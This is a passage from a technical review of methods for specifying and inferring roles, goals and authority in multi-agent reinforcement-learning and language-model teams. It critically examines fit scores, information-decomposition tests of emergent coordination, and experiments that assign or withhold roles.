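We can roughly measure structural fit as the average share of each trajectory that its role's common sequence covers. The sequence "fetch, chop, cook" covers 3/5 of A's and B's actions, and the servers' sequence covers 4/5 of C's and D's, so the fit is 0.7. Conformance is the share of actions that fall within the specified roles. The chef fetched and chopped, and the assistant cooked, so 3 of the 20 actions fell outside those roles, and conformance is 17/20, or 0.85.

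Fit can be high even when conformance is very low. Suppose the chef only fetched and chopped in every episode, while the assistant only cooked. The analyst would find very regular roles, and the fit could be perfect, but both agents would be breaking their specified roles at every step.

The fit also depends on where the analyst stops merging:

| Merging stops at a distance | Inferred roles | Rough structural fit |
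|---|---|---|
| below 0.2 | four: one for each agent | 1.0 |
| between 0.2 and 0.4 | three: A; B; C and D | 0.9 |
| between 0.4 and 0.8 | two: A and B; C and D | 0.7 |
| above 0.8 | one: all four agents | 0 |

An analyst who stops at 0.3 gets the three specified roles, with a better fit than the two-role answer. Someone who knows that the kitchen is supposed to have three roles might choose 0.3 in good faith, even though the widest gap in the tree does not favour it. Under this rough measure, the fit is perfect when every agent has its own role, which is also when the inferred roles show least about what the agents have in common. Whether TEMM's own score behaves the same way depends on its formula.

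### The experiments

The researchers tested MOISE+MARL in four simulated environments. In Predator-Prey, several predators must cooperate to catch prey. In Overcooked-AI, agents prepare and serve dishes, and the specified roles are chef, assistant and server. In the researchers' own warehouse simulation, agents deliver products and manage stock. In the fourth environment, agents defend a network against cyberattacks.

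For each environment, the researchers first trained agents with four established algorithms and no specification, and kept the algorithm whose agents earned the most reward. They then used that algorithm to train new agents with a specification at full hardness. They ran every combination of algorithm and environment on five parallel instances. In the table of results below, consistency measures how well the trained behaviour agrees with the specification.

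| Environment | Algorithm | Fit without specification | Fit with specification | Consistency with specification | Total reward, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-Prey | MADDPG | 0.43 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 200.1; 245.8 |
| Overcooked-AI | MAPPO | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 348.2; 391.2 |
| Warehouse | Q-Mix | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 257.4; 307.1 |
| Cyber-defence | COMA | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 162.4; 188.9 |

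The fit rose considerably in all four environments. The paper gives the rise in Predator-Prey from 0.43 to 0.87 as 44%, but the score rose by 0.44 points, which means it about doubled. The 89% rise it gives for Overcooked-AI is correct as a proportion of the original 0.48. Comparing the two percentages would wrongly suggest that the specification helped about twice as much in Overcooked-AI as in Predator-Prey.

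The specification also raised the total reward by between 12% and 23%, and rewards varied less between episodes. Restricting the agents' actions leaves them fewer policies to search through, which is how the researchers explain the faster training they observed, although a restriction might also be expected to lower their reward. The paper's tables don't separate the game's own rewards from the bonuses for specified goals. If the totals include the bonuses, some of the improvement comes from the extra points the specification awards.

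Some of the paper's conclusions about the algorithms have little support, because the table reports each algorithm in only one environment. For example, the paper describes Q-Mix as less stable than the other types of algorithm, and cites a standard deviation in reward of 13.8 for agents with a specification. The corresponding figure for MADDPG is 15.2, on a smaller total reward. Even if Q-Mix had shown the larger deviation, the warehouse environment could have caused it rather than the algorithm.

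### Roles without goals

The researchers also tested whether roles alone were enough. They compared MOISE+MARL with AGR+MARL, a version based on the Agent/Group/Role model, which describes an organisation by its groups and roles. *From Organisational Structure to Organisational Behaviour Formalisation* (2021) explains that MOISE+, unlike AGR, takes tasks into account explicitly, through goals, plans, resources and actions. So AGR+MARL keeps the roles but leaves out the explicit goals. The comparison covers three environments, but not cyber-defence.

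| Environment | Fit with no specification | Fit with roles only | Fit with roles and goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-Prey | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| Overcooked-AI | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Warehouse | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

Most of the improvement appeared only when the specification included goals. In Overcooked-AI, roles alone raised the fit by 0.10, to 0.58, and adding goals raised it by another 0.33, to 0.91. The paper again reports this second increase as 33%, although 0.91 is 57% higher than 0.58. Roles alone hardly changed the total reward, from 348.2 to 348.9, while the full specification raised it to 391.2.

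This suggests that telling agents what to achieve organises them more than telling them which actions belong to their role. But half of the fit score measures how closely the agents approach common goals, so we would expect bonuses for reaching specified goals to raise it. The paper doesn't report the structural and functional parts separately, so we cannot tell whether goals also made the agents' roles more distinct. Still, the doubling of fit in Predator-Prey is hard to attribute to the roles, since roles alone accounted for only 0.13 of the 0.44 points.

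### How much of the agreement is built in

The fit score compares the agents' behaviour with an organisation that TEMM inferred from the same behaviour. A high score therefore means roles and goals describe the agents well, whether or not they are the ones the designer wanted. Only the consistency score is relevant to conformance, and it ranged from 0.76 to 0.89.

At full hardness, the software removed the actions that the agents' roles forbade. The violation rate was therefore zero in every environment, which is not evidence that the agents had learned to respect their roles. TEMM then searched their trajectories for regular patterns and found ones that resembled the rules the software had just enforced. The paper fairly describes this agreement as internal consistency. Checking for this agreement is a sensible first test, because the researchers knew what TEMM ought to find. However, it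 provides little evidence of TEMM's accuracy when agents divide the work freely, which is when an analyst would most need it.

Lower hardness would provide a more demanding test, since the agents could then depart from their roles. The paper reports that violations were more frequent at lower hardness, and gives rates of 7.1% in Overcooked-AI and 7.8% in the warehouse at a hardness of 0. These are exactly the rates in the main table for agents trained with no specification. Either the figures come from the same runs or the softer version of the roles had no effect on the agents. The paper gives no figures for any hardness between 0 and 1, so it does not show how conformance changes as enforcement weakens.

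The violation rates without a specification are informative in themselves. They ranged from 7.1% to 12.3%, so agents that had never encountered the specified roles already kept to them most of the time. The games may simply demand much of this behaviour. In a kitchen, somebody has to chop the ingredients before anyone can cook them, and a sensible specification will reflect that. (The paper does not explain how it matched agents without roles to the rules that they might break.)

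The paper's table gives no consistency score for AGR+MARL or for agents trained without a specification. An analyst could calculate one for these agents by comparing the organisation inferred from them with the specification they never received. In Overcooked-AI, the constrained agents' score of 0.89 would be a small improvement if the unconstrained agents scored 0.80, but a large one if they scored 0.30.

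The fit score also needs a chance baseline. Clustering algorithms return clusters even when the data have no real groups, so agents that act at random would score above the minimum. If they scored 0.40, the 0.43 for unconstrained agents in Predator-Prey would be very weak evidence of an emergent organisation. An analyst could estimate the baseline by scoring random agents, or by shuffling the actions within each trajectory and running TEMM again. The analyst could also test arbitrary roles that are as strict as the real ones. Any rule that narrows an agent's choices tends to make its trajectories more alike, so part of the rise in fit might occur even with such roles.

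As the kitchen example showed, the person who configures the clustering can influence the result. Analysts must configure both of TEMM's clustering methods by hand, and the paper advises them to study the inferred roles and goals and remove whatever looks like noise. The paper doesn't mention hiding the specification from the person who makes these choices. The researchers also watched the agents in environments they could display, such as Predator-Prey, and confirmed that the agents behaved as their roles required. This is useful evidence that the scores correspond to visible behaviour, but the observers knew which roles to look for.

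The paper acknowledges another possible bias. The specifications covered every observation the agents could receive, so no agent met a situation that its role did not address. Real specifications usually have gaps, which give agents the most room to organise themselves differently. The paper also predicts that the method will have difficulty in environments where roles change over time.

KARMA proposes using inferred roles to design better ones. Agents would first train with few constraints, the analyst would infer roles from the resulting behaviour, and these roles would constrain the next round of training. Repeating this could save a designer a lot of work. However, agreement between specified and inferred roles would become less informative with every round, because the specification would itself come from earlier inferences. An accidental pattern from the first round could become a rule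 in the second, and the agents would then follow it reliably.

### Authority and the absence of roles

TEMM does not infer authority links. It can find that one role inherits from another, but inheritance means that the roles share behaviour, and the holder of one need not give orders to the holder of the other. A team could therefore score high on fit and consistency while the wrong agent directed the work. In the market-report team, for example, all four agents might produce the action sequences their roles require while the writer gave the orders, and no TEMM score would reflect this. Recovering a chain of command generally requires a record of who instructed whom and what happened next.

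An earlier method from the same group did report authority links. *A MARL-based Approach for Easing MAS Organization Engineering* (Soulé, Jamont and colleagues, 2024) presents AOMEA, which infers an organisation from trained agents for a designer to use as a blueprint. The designer first specifies which patterns of observations and actions indicate a role or a link. In the paper's example, an agent that observes "order received" and then either applies the order or does nothing is a follower, and another pattern indicates that a leader has authority over a follower.

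In a predator-prey game with communication, AOMEA reported authority links between a leader and the other predators, which helped them circle the prey. But the game already distinguishes the leader from the other predators, and the designer had defined in advance what authority would look like. The result is some evidence that the agents used the arrangement the game provided, but it does not show that the method could discover a leader nobody had planned for. The definition of a follower is also very permissive, since it includes an agent that receives an order and does nothing, and one that ignores every order.

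Soulé and colleagues describe authority in KARMA as a pattern of dependency, in which one agent's decisions take priority over another's in certain situations. Their example is a graph for an attack that floods a service with traffic, where the agent that handles such attacks has authority over the agents that handle bottlenecks, failures and resources. They give no threshold for when dependency counts as authority. Two agents may also act in sequence because both are reacting to the same surge in traffic, without either directing the other.

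AOMEA's other results illustrate what inference from trained agents can find when the designer imposes nothing. The researchers trained agents without a specification in four environments and described the results qualitatively:

- In Pistonball, a row of pistons moves a ball from right to left. Most of the pistons had similar trajectories, which indicated one common role.
- In a game where knights and archers fight zombies, the archers tended to keep away from the zombies and the knights tended to approach them. The game had already given them different abilities.
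- In the predator-prey game, the roles were also different from the start, and distinctive strategies were rare.
- In a simulation of drones defending their network against malicious software, no clear roles emerged.

The pistons and the drones are the most informative cases, because the roles of the knights, archers and predators came largely from the games. A drone near one it suspected tended to switch off its communication and turn it on again later, and drones that sent messages often seemed to attract their neighbours' suspicion. A simple decision tree, written by hand from these findings, scored close to the top five results for the challenge. Behaviour can therefore be regular enough to help a designer without forming roles.

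A method for inferring organisation should be able to find that agents have no roles, as AOMEA did for the drones. TEMM's score does not seem able to show this. In the MOISE+MARL experiments, unconstrained agents in the cyber-defence environment had a fit of 0.45, about the same as agents in the other environments. The two studies used different training methods, so the drones' lack of roles may not carry over to these agents. But without a baseline for chance, a fit of 0.45 could mean a weak organisation or none.

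### Roles as learned vectors

In other methods, agents develop roles as they learn. A role in these methods is a vector that a neural network calculates from an agent's trajectory and that influences the agent's choice of action. In *R3DM*, Goel, Omama and colleagues (2025) credit ROMA (2020) as the first method to learn a space of such roles from agents' observations and histories. RODE (2021) simplified learning by associating each role with a fixed subset of the possible actions, but Goel and colleagues argue that these fixed subsets prevent effective coordination.

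They also object to deriving roles only from the past. In their example, two drones have to put out two separate fires. If the drones have seen much the same things so far, a method that looks only at their histories will probably give them the same role, and both will fly to the same fire. R3DM therefore trains roles to be informative about what an agent will do next as well as what it has done. It measures this with mutual information, defined for a role *m* and a trajectory *τ* as the average value of

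log [ *p*(*τ* | *m*) / *p*(*τ*) ],

where *p*(*τ*) is the probability of the trajectory and *p*(*τ* | *m*) is its probability for an agent in that role. Suppose a drone flies to the eastern fire in half of the episodes and to the western fire in the rest. If its role settles which fire it goes to, the ratio is 1 divided by 1/2, and the mutual information is log 2, or one bit. If the role has no connection with the direction, the ratio is 1 and the mutual information is 0.

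Calculating this quantity directly is impractical, so R3DM maximises a lower bound that has two parts. For the past, it groups agents by their histories and trains the network to give agents similar vectors if they are in the same group and different vectors otherwise. For the future, it gives agents extra rewards. One reward is larger when an agent's role makes its choice of action differ more from the average over all roles. Another is larger when knowing the role improves a prediction of what the agent will observe next. The designer fixes the number of roles in advance, but an agent's role can change during an episode.

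Goel and colleagues tested R3DM on two sets of combat scenarios based on the computer game StarCraft. It won more often than existing methods, improving the win rate by up to 20%. The comparison is good evidence that learned roles can help a team play well, which is the method's purpose.

One advantage of a role vector over a role inferred by TEMM is that an analyst could replace it with another agent's vector and observe whether the behaviour changes. This is possible because the vector is an input to the agent's policy, whereas a TEMM role only describes past behaviour. But a vector such as (0.3, −1.2, 0.8) has no name and doesn't specify a duty. If both drones fly to the eastern fire, nothing in the vectors indicates which one should have gone west. A designer would need a separate rule to assign a drone to each fire.

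The two approaches are compatible, and CybMASDE offers ROMA as a training algorithm alongside constraints from MOISE+. An analyst could also run TEMM on agents trained by R3DM without any specification. Their fit would probably still be high, because R3DM rewards agents for behaving in ways that distinguish their roles.

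## Testing statistically whether a group is organised at all

Clustering can assign roles even to agents that do not interact, so an analyst needs a separate test of whether a group is organised at all. The test has to account for agents that behave alike only because they read the same task. Information theory can separate the information agents have in common from the information present only when they are considered together.

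The basic quantity is mutual information, which R3DM uses to link agents' roles to their behaviour. The mutual information of variables *X* and *Y*, written *I*(*X*; *Y*), is how much learning one reduces uncertainty about the other on average. It is 0 exactly when the variables are independent. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin.

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, split the information that two sources provide about a target into four parts. Redundancy (*R*) is information that either source provides alone. Each source may also have unique information (*U*<sub>1</sub> or *U*<sub>2</sub>), which the other lacks. Synergy (*S*) is information that only the two sources together provide. The parts must satisfy three equations:

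- *I*(*X*<sub>1</sub>; *Y*) = *R* + *U*<sub>1</sub>
- *I*(*X*<sub>2</sub>; *Y*) = *R* + *U*<sub>2</sub>
- *I*(*X*<sub>1</sub>, *X*<sub>2</sub>; *Y*) = *R* + *U*<sub>1</sub> + *U*<sub>2</sub> + *S*

Suppose two agents see the same coin toss and both report it, and the target is the result of that toss. Either report provides 1 bit about the target, and both together still provide only 1 bit, so all the information is redundant. Now suppose each agent tosses its own coin, and the target is the exclusive-or of the two results, which is "win" if the coins differ and "lose" if they match. Knowing one coin leaves the chance of winning at one half, so either coin alone provides 0 bits, but both together determine the outcome and provide 1 bit.

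| Case | One agent alone | Both agents | Redundancy | Unique information | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying one coin | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or of two coins | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |

If none of the parts can be negative, the equations allow no other answer in either case.

Neither pattern proves that the agents coordinated. The agents that report the same coin toss may never have communicated, and those with separate coins act independently, since the synergy comes from the rule that combines their tosses. To get evidence of coordination, an analyst needs to choose a target that depends on how the agents respond to events, such as their next actions, and compare the result with that for agents that cannot be coordinating.

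### Riedl's guessing game

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) took this approach with groups of ten language-model agents. In each round, every agent chooses a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents then learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They cannot talk or see one another's numbers, and they do not know the size of the group. Human groups can solve this game reliably by developing complementary roles.

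Identical agents usually get stuck. If the target is 137 and ten agents all guess 13, the total is 130, which is too low. If they all move to 14, the total is 140, which is too high, and they may alternate between the two forever. They could succeed if seven guessed 14 and three guessed 13, but nobody tells them who should guess which number.

The experiment had three randomised conditions, with 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each:

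- In the plain condition, the prompt gave the goal and advised agents to use binary search, which means guessing the midpoint of the remaining range.
- In the persona condition, each agent also received a description of a character. One was a Serbian quantum-computing engineer who likes classical music.
- In the third condition, agents had personas and an instruction to consider what the others might guess, what roles they might be playing, and how to complement them.

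Success rates did not differ significantly between conditions, so Riedl's main findings are about how the groups behaved rather than how well they performed. No groups received the instruction without personas, so the experiment cannot show whether the instruction would have worked alone.

### The tests and their baselines

Riedl subtracted an equal share of the target from each guess and sorted the results into two categories, high and low. The pair test, which the paper calls emergence capacity, measures the synergistic information that two agents' current guesses give about their next guesses taken together. A group's score is the median over its 45 pairs.

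Another test, the practical criterion, compares the whole group with its parts. If *V* is the group's error, its total minus the target, the score is

*I*(*V*<sub>now</sub>; *V*<sub>next</sub>) − Σ *I*(*X*<sub>*k*, now</sub>; *V*<sub>next</sub>),

where the sum covers all the agents. A positive score means that the group's error predicts its own next value better than the agents' separate predictions added together. A negative score is inconclusive, because the formula subtracts shared information once for every agent. If ten agents moved between high and low in perfect unison, the error and each agent could all provide 1 bit, and the score would be 1 − 10 = −9.

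Riedl also calculated how well three agents jointly predict the group's next error, and how much better they predict it than the best pair among them. A separate regression tested whether some agents consistently guessed higher than others or changed their guesses at different rates.

Each score needs a baseline, because all ten agents hear the same feedback and might move together for that reason alone. Riedl used several:

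- Swapping guesses between agents within each round keeps the round's total but removes stable individual habits.
- Shuffling the order of short blocks of rounds breaks the connection between one round and the next.
- Removing each agent's trend over time prevents steady convergence from looking like coordination.
- Simulated agents that follow binary search mechanically show what the feedback would produce without any coordination. The paper calls this the functional baseline.

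The paper is unclear about how the block shuffle works. According to the main text, it preserves each agent's own pattern over time, but the appendix describes moving the blocks for all agents together, which would break up those patterns too. An agent's habit of repeating itself could then raise the real score above the baseline.

### What the groups did

The table gives the main results for GPT-4.1. A *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the baseline alone explained the data, and researchers usually call a value below 0.05 significant.

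| Result | Plain | Personas | Personas and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant pair synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Whole group against parts, *p* | 1.5 × 10<sup>−16</sup> | 6.6 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 0.02 |
| Prediction by three agents, *p* | 0.974 | 0.846 | 3.5 × 10<sup>−14</sup> |
| Pair synergy with three categories, trends removed, *p* | 0.0004 | 3.2 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | 0.991 |
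| Pair synergy with three categories, functional baseline, *p* | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |

Pair synergy was significant in far more groups than the 5% expected by chance. When Riedl compared whole groups with their parts, however, only about 3.5% of groups had a significant result, which is below the chance rate. The tiny *p*-values in that row come from pooling 200 groups that tended slightly in the same direction. They are evidence about groups of this kind on average, and the test is of very little use for examining a single team.

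Three agents' guesses jointly predicted the next error better than the baseline only in groups told to think about others, which was the instruction's clearest effect. But adding a third agent to the best pair barely improved the prediction, so Riedl attributes the predictability to agents aligning with the shared feedback rather than to complex three-way combinations, which makes the result closer to copying one coin than to the exclusive-or.

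The pair test gave opposite results depending on the baseline. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three categories and removed time trends, the plain and persona groups showed synergy and the instructed groups did not. Against the functional baseline, only the instructed groups showed synergy. Riedl considers this baseline stricter because it removes whatever agents would do by following the feedback independently. That is a good reason to prefer it, but the remaining evidence for pair synergy is a *p*-value of 0.025, which would not be significant after a standard correction for testing three conditions.

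The link with performance is also weak. Riedl measured synergy over only the first ten rounds, because successful groups stop early and have shorter records. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but groups with both did better (*p* = 0.014). The estimated effect of the instruction on success through synergy was just short of significant (*p* = 0.053).

### What the personas changed

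Personas are the closest this experiment comes to assigned roles. They made agents differ from one another more consistently, with some tending to guess high and others low. The added instruction increased these differences further. Some agents referred in their reasoning to their character's experience, such as rounding up cattle.

Which personas a group received made no detectable difference. Riedl wrote a prompt that generated 20 personas, and each group drew ten. A joint test of all 20 found no effect on success (*p* = 0.239), the number of rounds needed (*p* = 0.144) or synergy (*p* = 0.66). Groups with more varied personas did no better. Riedl concludes that having distinct identities mattered more than what those identities were.

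A persona therefore constrains an agent much less than a specified role does. The engineer's description does not require any particular guess, so no guess can violate it and an analyst cannot measure conformance. The instruction came closer to specifying an organisation, since it called for a division of work and mentioned guessing higher or lower as possible roles, but it left the agents to decide who would do what.

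Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups per condition. The table gives the share of groups whose agents differed significantly and the share that found the target, in the order plain, personas, and personas with the instruction.

| Model | Groups with differing agents | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86%, 92%, 80% | 11%, 14%, 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68%, 77%, 86% | 53%, 59%, 61% |
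| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 64%, 77%, 86% | 60%, 75%, 71% |
| Qwen3 | 89%, 94%, 97% | 51%, 71%, 58% |

Differences between agents are not enough to show that a group is organised. Agents using the small Llama model differed in most groups, yet the groups usually kept swinging between too high and too low. Agents can also differ just because some adjust their guesses faster, and Riedl found significantly different rates of change in 32% of groups. The GPT-4.1 agents also had stable differences in the level of their guesses, which Riedl takes as evidence that speed of adjustment did not fully explain how they differed.

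The results of the information tests varied by model. With time trends removed, Gemini showed pair synergy in the plain and instructed conditions but not with personas alone, while the larger Llama model showed it only with personas alone. Qwen3 showed it in all three conditions, but its agents tended to reason in endless loops about what the others were doing. Riedl had to tell them to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering it.

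### Should claims of emergence require this test?

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, argue that researchers cannot compare claims of emergence, or properly dispute them, without a shared criterion. "Synergy", for example, can mean an interaction between parts of one model, a team that outperforms a single agent, or a person who does better with an AI system. They propose that behaviour is emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to its task.

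This would rule out some weak arguments. A team of ten agents might outperform one agent just because it has ten attempts, so its success alone would not show that the agents combined anything. Riedl and Rosas also ask researchers to report the choices a result depends on, including what counts as a part, the target, the time interval, the baseline and the definition of redundancy. Researchers should check that their software gives the right answers for known cases such as copying and exclusive-or.

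They consider the objection that simpler measures would do, since full decomposition needs a lot of data and computation. They agree that researchers can keep using simpler measures and treat decomposition as a guide to interpreting them. This makes the proposal more practical but its criterion less precise, because researchers who never calculate synergy can still disagree about whether their simpler evidence implies it.

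Their sense of "emergent" is also too narrow to explain an organisation. Suppose the writer in the market-report team chooses between two sources, and the researcher and the checker always use the one it chooses. All three then use the same source, so their actions carry redundant information about which source the report uses. The team has a clear leader whom nobody appointed, but no synergy about the choice of source. A low synergy score is therefore poor evidence that a group has no emergent organisation, especially if its members are obedient.

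### Competing definitions of synergy

The copying and exclusive-or cases are unusually easy. In general there are three equations and four unknown parts, so a researcher has to define one part separately. Williams and Beer defined redundancy with a measure called *I*<sub>min</sub>. For each outcome, *I*<sub>min</sub> compares how much information each of the two sources provides about it and takes the smaller amount, then averages these minimums over all outcomes.

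*A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argued that *I*<sub>min</sub> does not fully capture redundancy. The standard counterexample has two independent coins and a target that records both. Each coin provides 1 bit about the target, so *I*<sub>min</sub> gives 1 bit of redundancy, although the coins provide information about different things. Together the coins provide 2 bits, so the equations assign the remaining bit to synergy, even though the coins are unrelated. Under other measures, each coin provides 1 bit of unique information and there is no synergy.

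This matters for Riedl's pair test, which uses *I*<sub>min</sub> and has the same form of target, the next guesses of both agents. If two agents never interact, and each repeats its last choice nine times out of ten and guesses high and low equally often overall, *I*<sub>min</sub> still gives their current choices about 0.53 bits of synergy about their next ones. Only a baseline that reproduces the agents' individual habits can remove this false signal. This is another reason to take the functional baseline seriously, and to doubt the pair synergy in groups that did not exceed it.

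Riedl repeated the pair test with another measure, minimum mutual information, which takes the smaller of the two sources' total contributions. But as Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, explain, this measure shares the weakness of *I*<sub>min</sub>, since it compares amounts of information without checking whether the content is the same. It gives the same answer for the two coins. Riedl and Rosas themselves recommend a second measure from a different family, one that could disagree with the first. (They also describe minimum mutual information as the measure used in the 2025 experiment, whereas Riedl's paper gives *I*<sub>min</sub> as the main one.)

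Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches and no consensus on the best. Part of the disagreement may be permanent. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, prove that no decomposition can have all three of the following properties:

- No part is ever negative.
- Redundancy about a two-part target equals the redundancy about one component plus the redundancy about the other once the first is known.
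- Relabelling the outcomes makes no difference.

Ordinary mutual information has the corresponding properties. Some researchers accept negative parts, but they then have to explain what a negative amount of shared information means. *Partial Information Decomposition When Some Sources Are Known* (2026) still treats this as an open problem.

The dispute affects some of Riedl's results more than others. The comparison of the whole group with its parts and the tests on three agents use only ordinary mutual information, so they do not depend on a definition of redundancy.

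### Short runs and large groups

Estimates from short records tend to be too high, because a few observations can form a pattern by chance. With two categories, the pair test sorts observations into 16 combinations (two for each agent's current guess, multiplied by four for their joint next guesses). With three categories, there are 81. A group that finishes in ten rounds provides only nine observations. Riedl reduced the bias by adding half an observation to the count for every combination and by subtracting the score of shuffled data.

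These corrections can themselves distort the scores. When Riedl compared whole groups with their parts, the largest corrected score was 4.88. The group's error had only two categories, so its current value could provide at most 1 bit of information about its next value. The rest of the score must have come from subtracting a very negative baseline. The median score was much smaller, at 0.07 after Riedl removed time trends. In a check limited to the first ten rounds, only the instructed groups remained significant (*p* = 0.028).

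Larger groups make full decomposition impractical, because redundancy and synergy can occur among every combination of agents. Matthias and colleagues give formulas for the number of parts and the number of equations that constrain them, from which these values follow:

| Agents | Parts | Equations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 18 | 7 |
| 4 | 166 | 15 |
| 5 | 7,579 | 31 |
| 6 | 7,828,352 | 63 |

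Riedl and Rosas consider full decomposition intractable for six or more sources. Even with three, the parts can fail to add up to the total. *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) describes a case whose sources are two independent coin flips and their exclusive-or, with all three together as the target. The total information is 2 bits, since any two values determine the third, but the standard rules produce three parts of 1 bit each. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) argues that changing which parts are added together cannot fix this in general, because two systems can have identical parts but different totals.

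Analysts therefore usually examine small subsets of agents, as Riedl did, which can miss organisation that involves more agents. If an outcome depends on whether an odd number of three coins land heads, knowing any two of the coins gives 0 bits of information about it. Taking the median over pairs can also hide a small organised subgroup. In a group of ten, two agents could coordinate perfectly while the other eight ignored everyone, and the one high score among the 45 pairs would barely move the median.

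### Structure without roles or leaders

A positive result against a good baseline is evidence that the agents' behaviour has a structure that independent action does not explain. It can justify looking more closely at who does what, including trying to infer named roles by clustering, but it does not identify those roles. Pair synergy stays the same if the two agents are swapped, so it cannot show which of them leads, and Riedl explicitly claims no causal direction beyond the order of events. The agents in the guessing game also had no way to give each other orders.

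An analyst can get closer to measuring leadership by choosing different variables. Suppose the manager and the writer each tell the researcher which of two sources to use, and each picks independently and with equal probability. If the researcher always uses the writer's choice, the writer's message provides 1 bit about what the researcher does and the manager's provides 0. If none of the parts can be negative, the equations then assign 1 bit of unique information to the writer and 0 to every other part. This is evidence that the researcher follows the writer, but the numbers would be the same whether the specification gave authority to the writer, to the manager or to neither.

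## Experiments that assign, withhold or vary roles and authority

An experimenter can test whether the researcher follows the writer because of the specification or in spite of it by changing the specification and running the team again. If the writer leads just as much when the chart gives the manager more authority or less, the chart probably isn't the reason. Several recent studies have made such comparisons with teams of language models. Some gave the agents no roles or let them choose their own, while others changed who could give orders or whether the workers knew who could.

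### Groups without assigned roles

In *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, El Kandoussi (2026) put language models in a group chat and gave them a fictional project to plan, usually a food delivery app with a budget of €50,000. The system prompt told each agent its own nickname and the others' nicknames, but assigned no roles and gave no instructions about behaviour. The 208 runs, in 12 series, produced 13,786 messages.

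Two other models labelled every message, and a label counted only if both applied it. Five labels described an agent's habits:

- assigning a task to another agent by name;
- agreeing with another agent by name;
- commenting on the conversation itself;
- naming at least two specific technologies;
- writing fewer than 15 words with no real content.

An agent's profile records how often it shows each habit. El Kandoussi compares two profiles, *a* and *b*, by their cosine similarity:

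Σ *a*<sub>*i*</sub>*b*<sub>*i*</sub> / (√Σ *a*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>2</sup> × √Σ *b*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>2</sup>).

The result is 1 if the agents show the same habits in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no habits in common. For example, suppose one agent assigns tasks in 40% of its messages and agrees in 10%, while another does the reverse. Their similarity is 0.08/0.17, or about 0.47.

The average similarity was 0.56 in groups of different models and 0.85 in groups of eight copies of one model, Llama 3.3 70B. The different models differed without the personas that made copies of one model differ in Riedl's study.

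This is good evidence that the agents in mixed groups behaved differently from one another, but weaker evidence that they divided the work. The differences between models were consistent enough across runs to be significant for all five habits, as we would expect if each model had its own style and kept it in every group. The evidence for a division of work would be stronger if a model changed its role depending on which other models were present.

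The experiment did test whether agents adapted to a missing member, because the mixed groups included another model, DeepSeek R1, which the host had withdrawn. Every call to it returned an error notice. In the 21 baseline runs, the other agents responded to its absence 13 times. They only noted the absence in eight cases, took over its work in two and redistributed tasks in three. These five changes to the division of work are too few to establish a regular pattern.

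El Kandoussi also ran the agents alone and found that 4.2% of their messages had any of the five labels, compared with 64.3% in groups. El Kandoussi concludes that the profiles emerge from interaction, but two of the labels require another named agent, so a lone agent could not have received them. The technology label is a better test because it needs no partner, and its frequency fell from 39% in groups to 4% alone. Being in a group therefore changed what the agents wrote about, but this does not show that they had roles.

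When El Kandoussi replaced the neutral nicknames in the prompt with the models' real names, similarity rose from 0.56 to 0.77, and with an empty prompt it reached 0.89. Removing only the list of other agents made no difference. None of these prompts assigned a role, so an analyst who compared only role descriptions could miss what made the teams behave differently.

The experiment did not measure how good the plans were. The label for assigning tasks records only that an agent gave an order, so an agent would still look like a leader if its colleagues ignored every order.

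Other agents may not follow an expert even when they know who it is. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, gave teams of four models no roles, let them discuss a problem for four rounds and took a majority vote. In some runs, the prompt told the team which member had the most expertise. The researchers measured how far the team fell short of its best member:

(best member's score − team's score) / best member's score.

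A team's shortfall is measured relative to its best member's score, so if the best member answers 80% of the questions correctly and the team answers 60%, the shortfall is 25%. On five question-answering benchmarks, the shortfall ranged from 6.3% to 41.1%. In tasks where one agent held all the expert information, telling the others which agent was the expert improved the result only modestly. In the transcripts, the agents tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's.

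In these teams, the label "expert" correctly described what an agent knew, but the other agents were not required to follow it. The same tendency to compromise also helped, as teams lost little performance when one member was instructed to sabotage them.

### Letting agents choose their roles

Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, argues that designers should give agents a mission and a protocol for working together and let them choose their own roles. The study covers more than 25,000 task runs with groups of 4 to 256 agents. The table describes the four main protocols and their results in a pilot with eight GPT-4.1 mini agents. A model scored the quality of the solutions from 0.25 to 1.

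| Protocol | Who chooses the roles | What agents can see when they choose or start work | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent, for everyone | The coordinator's assignment | 0.640 |
| Sequential | Each agent, in a fixed order | Finished work of all earlier agents | 0.724 |
| Broadcast | Each agent | Roles that the others intend to take | 0.510 |
| Shared | Each agent | Roles that agents took in earlier tasks | 0.503 |

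The sequential protocol scored 44% higher than the shared protocol, in which the agents had the most autonomy. In a later comparison, 16 agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 14% higher with the sequential protocol than with a coordinator (0.875 versus 0.767). The difference was about 12% for DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5.

These comparisons changed both who chose the roles and how much of each other's work the agents could read. Under the coordinator protocol, all agents except the coordinator work at the same time, so none of them can read what another has written. The last of 16 agents under the sequential protocol can read the work of the previous 15, so it can fill gaps and avoid repetition, and could do so even if someone else had assigned its role.

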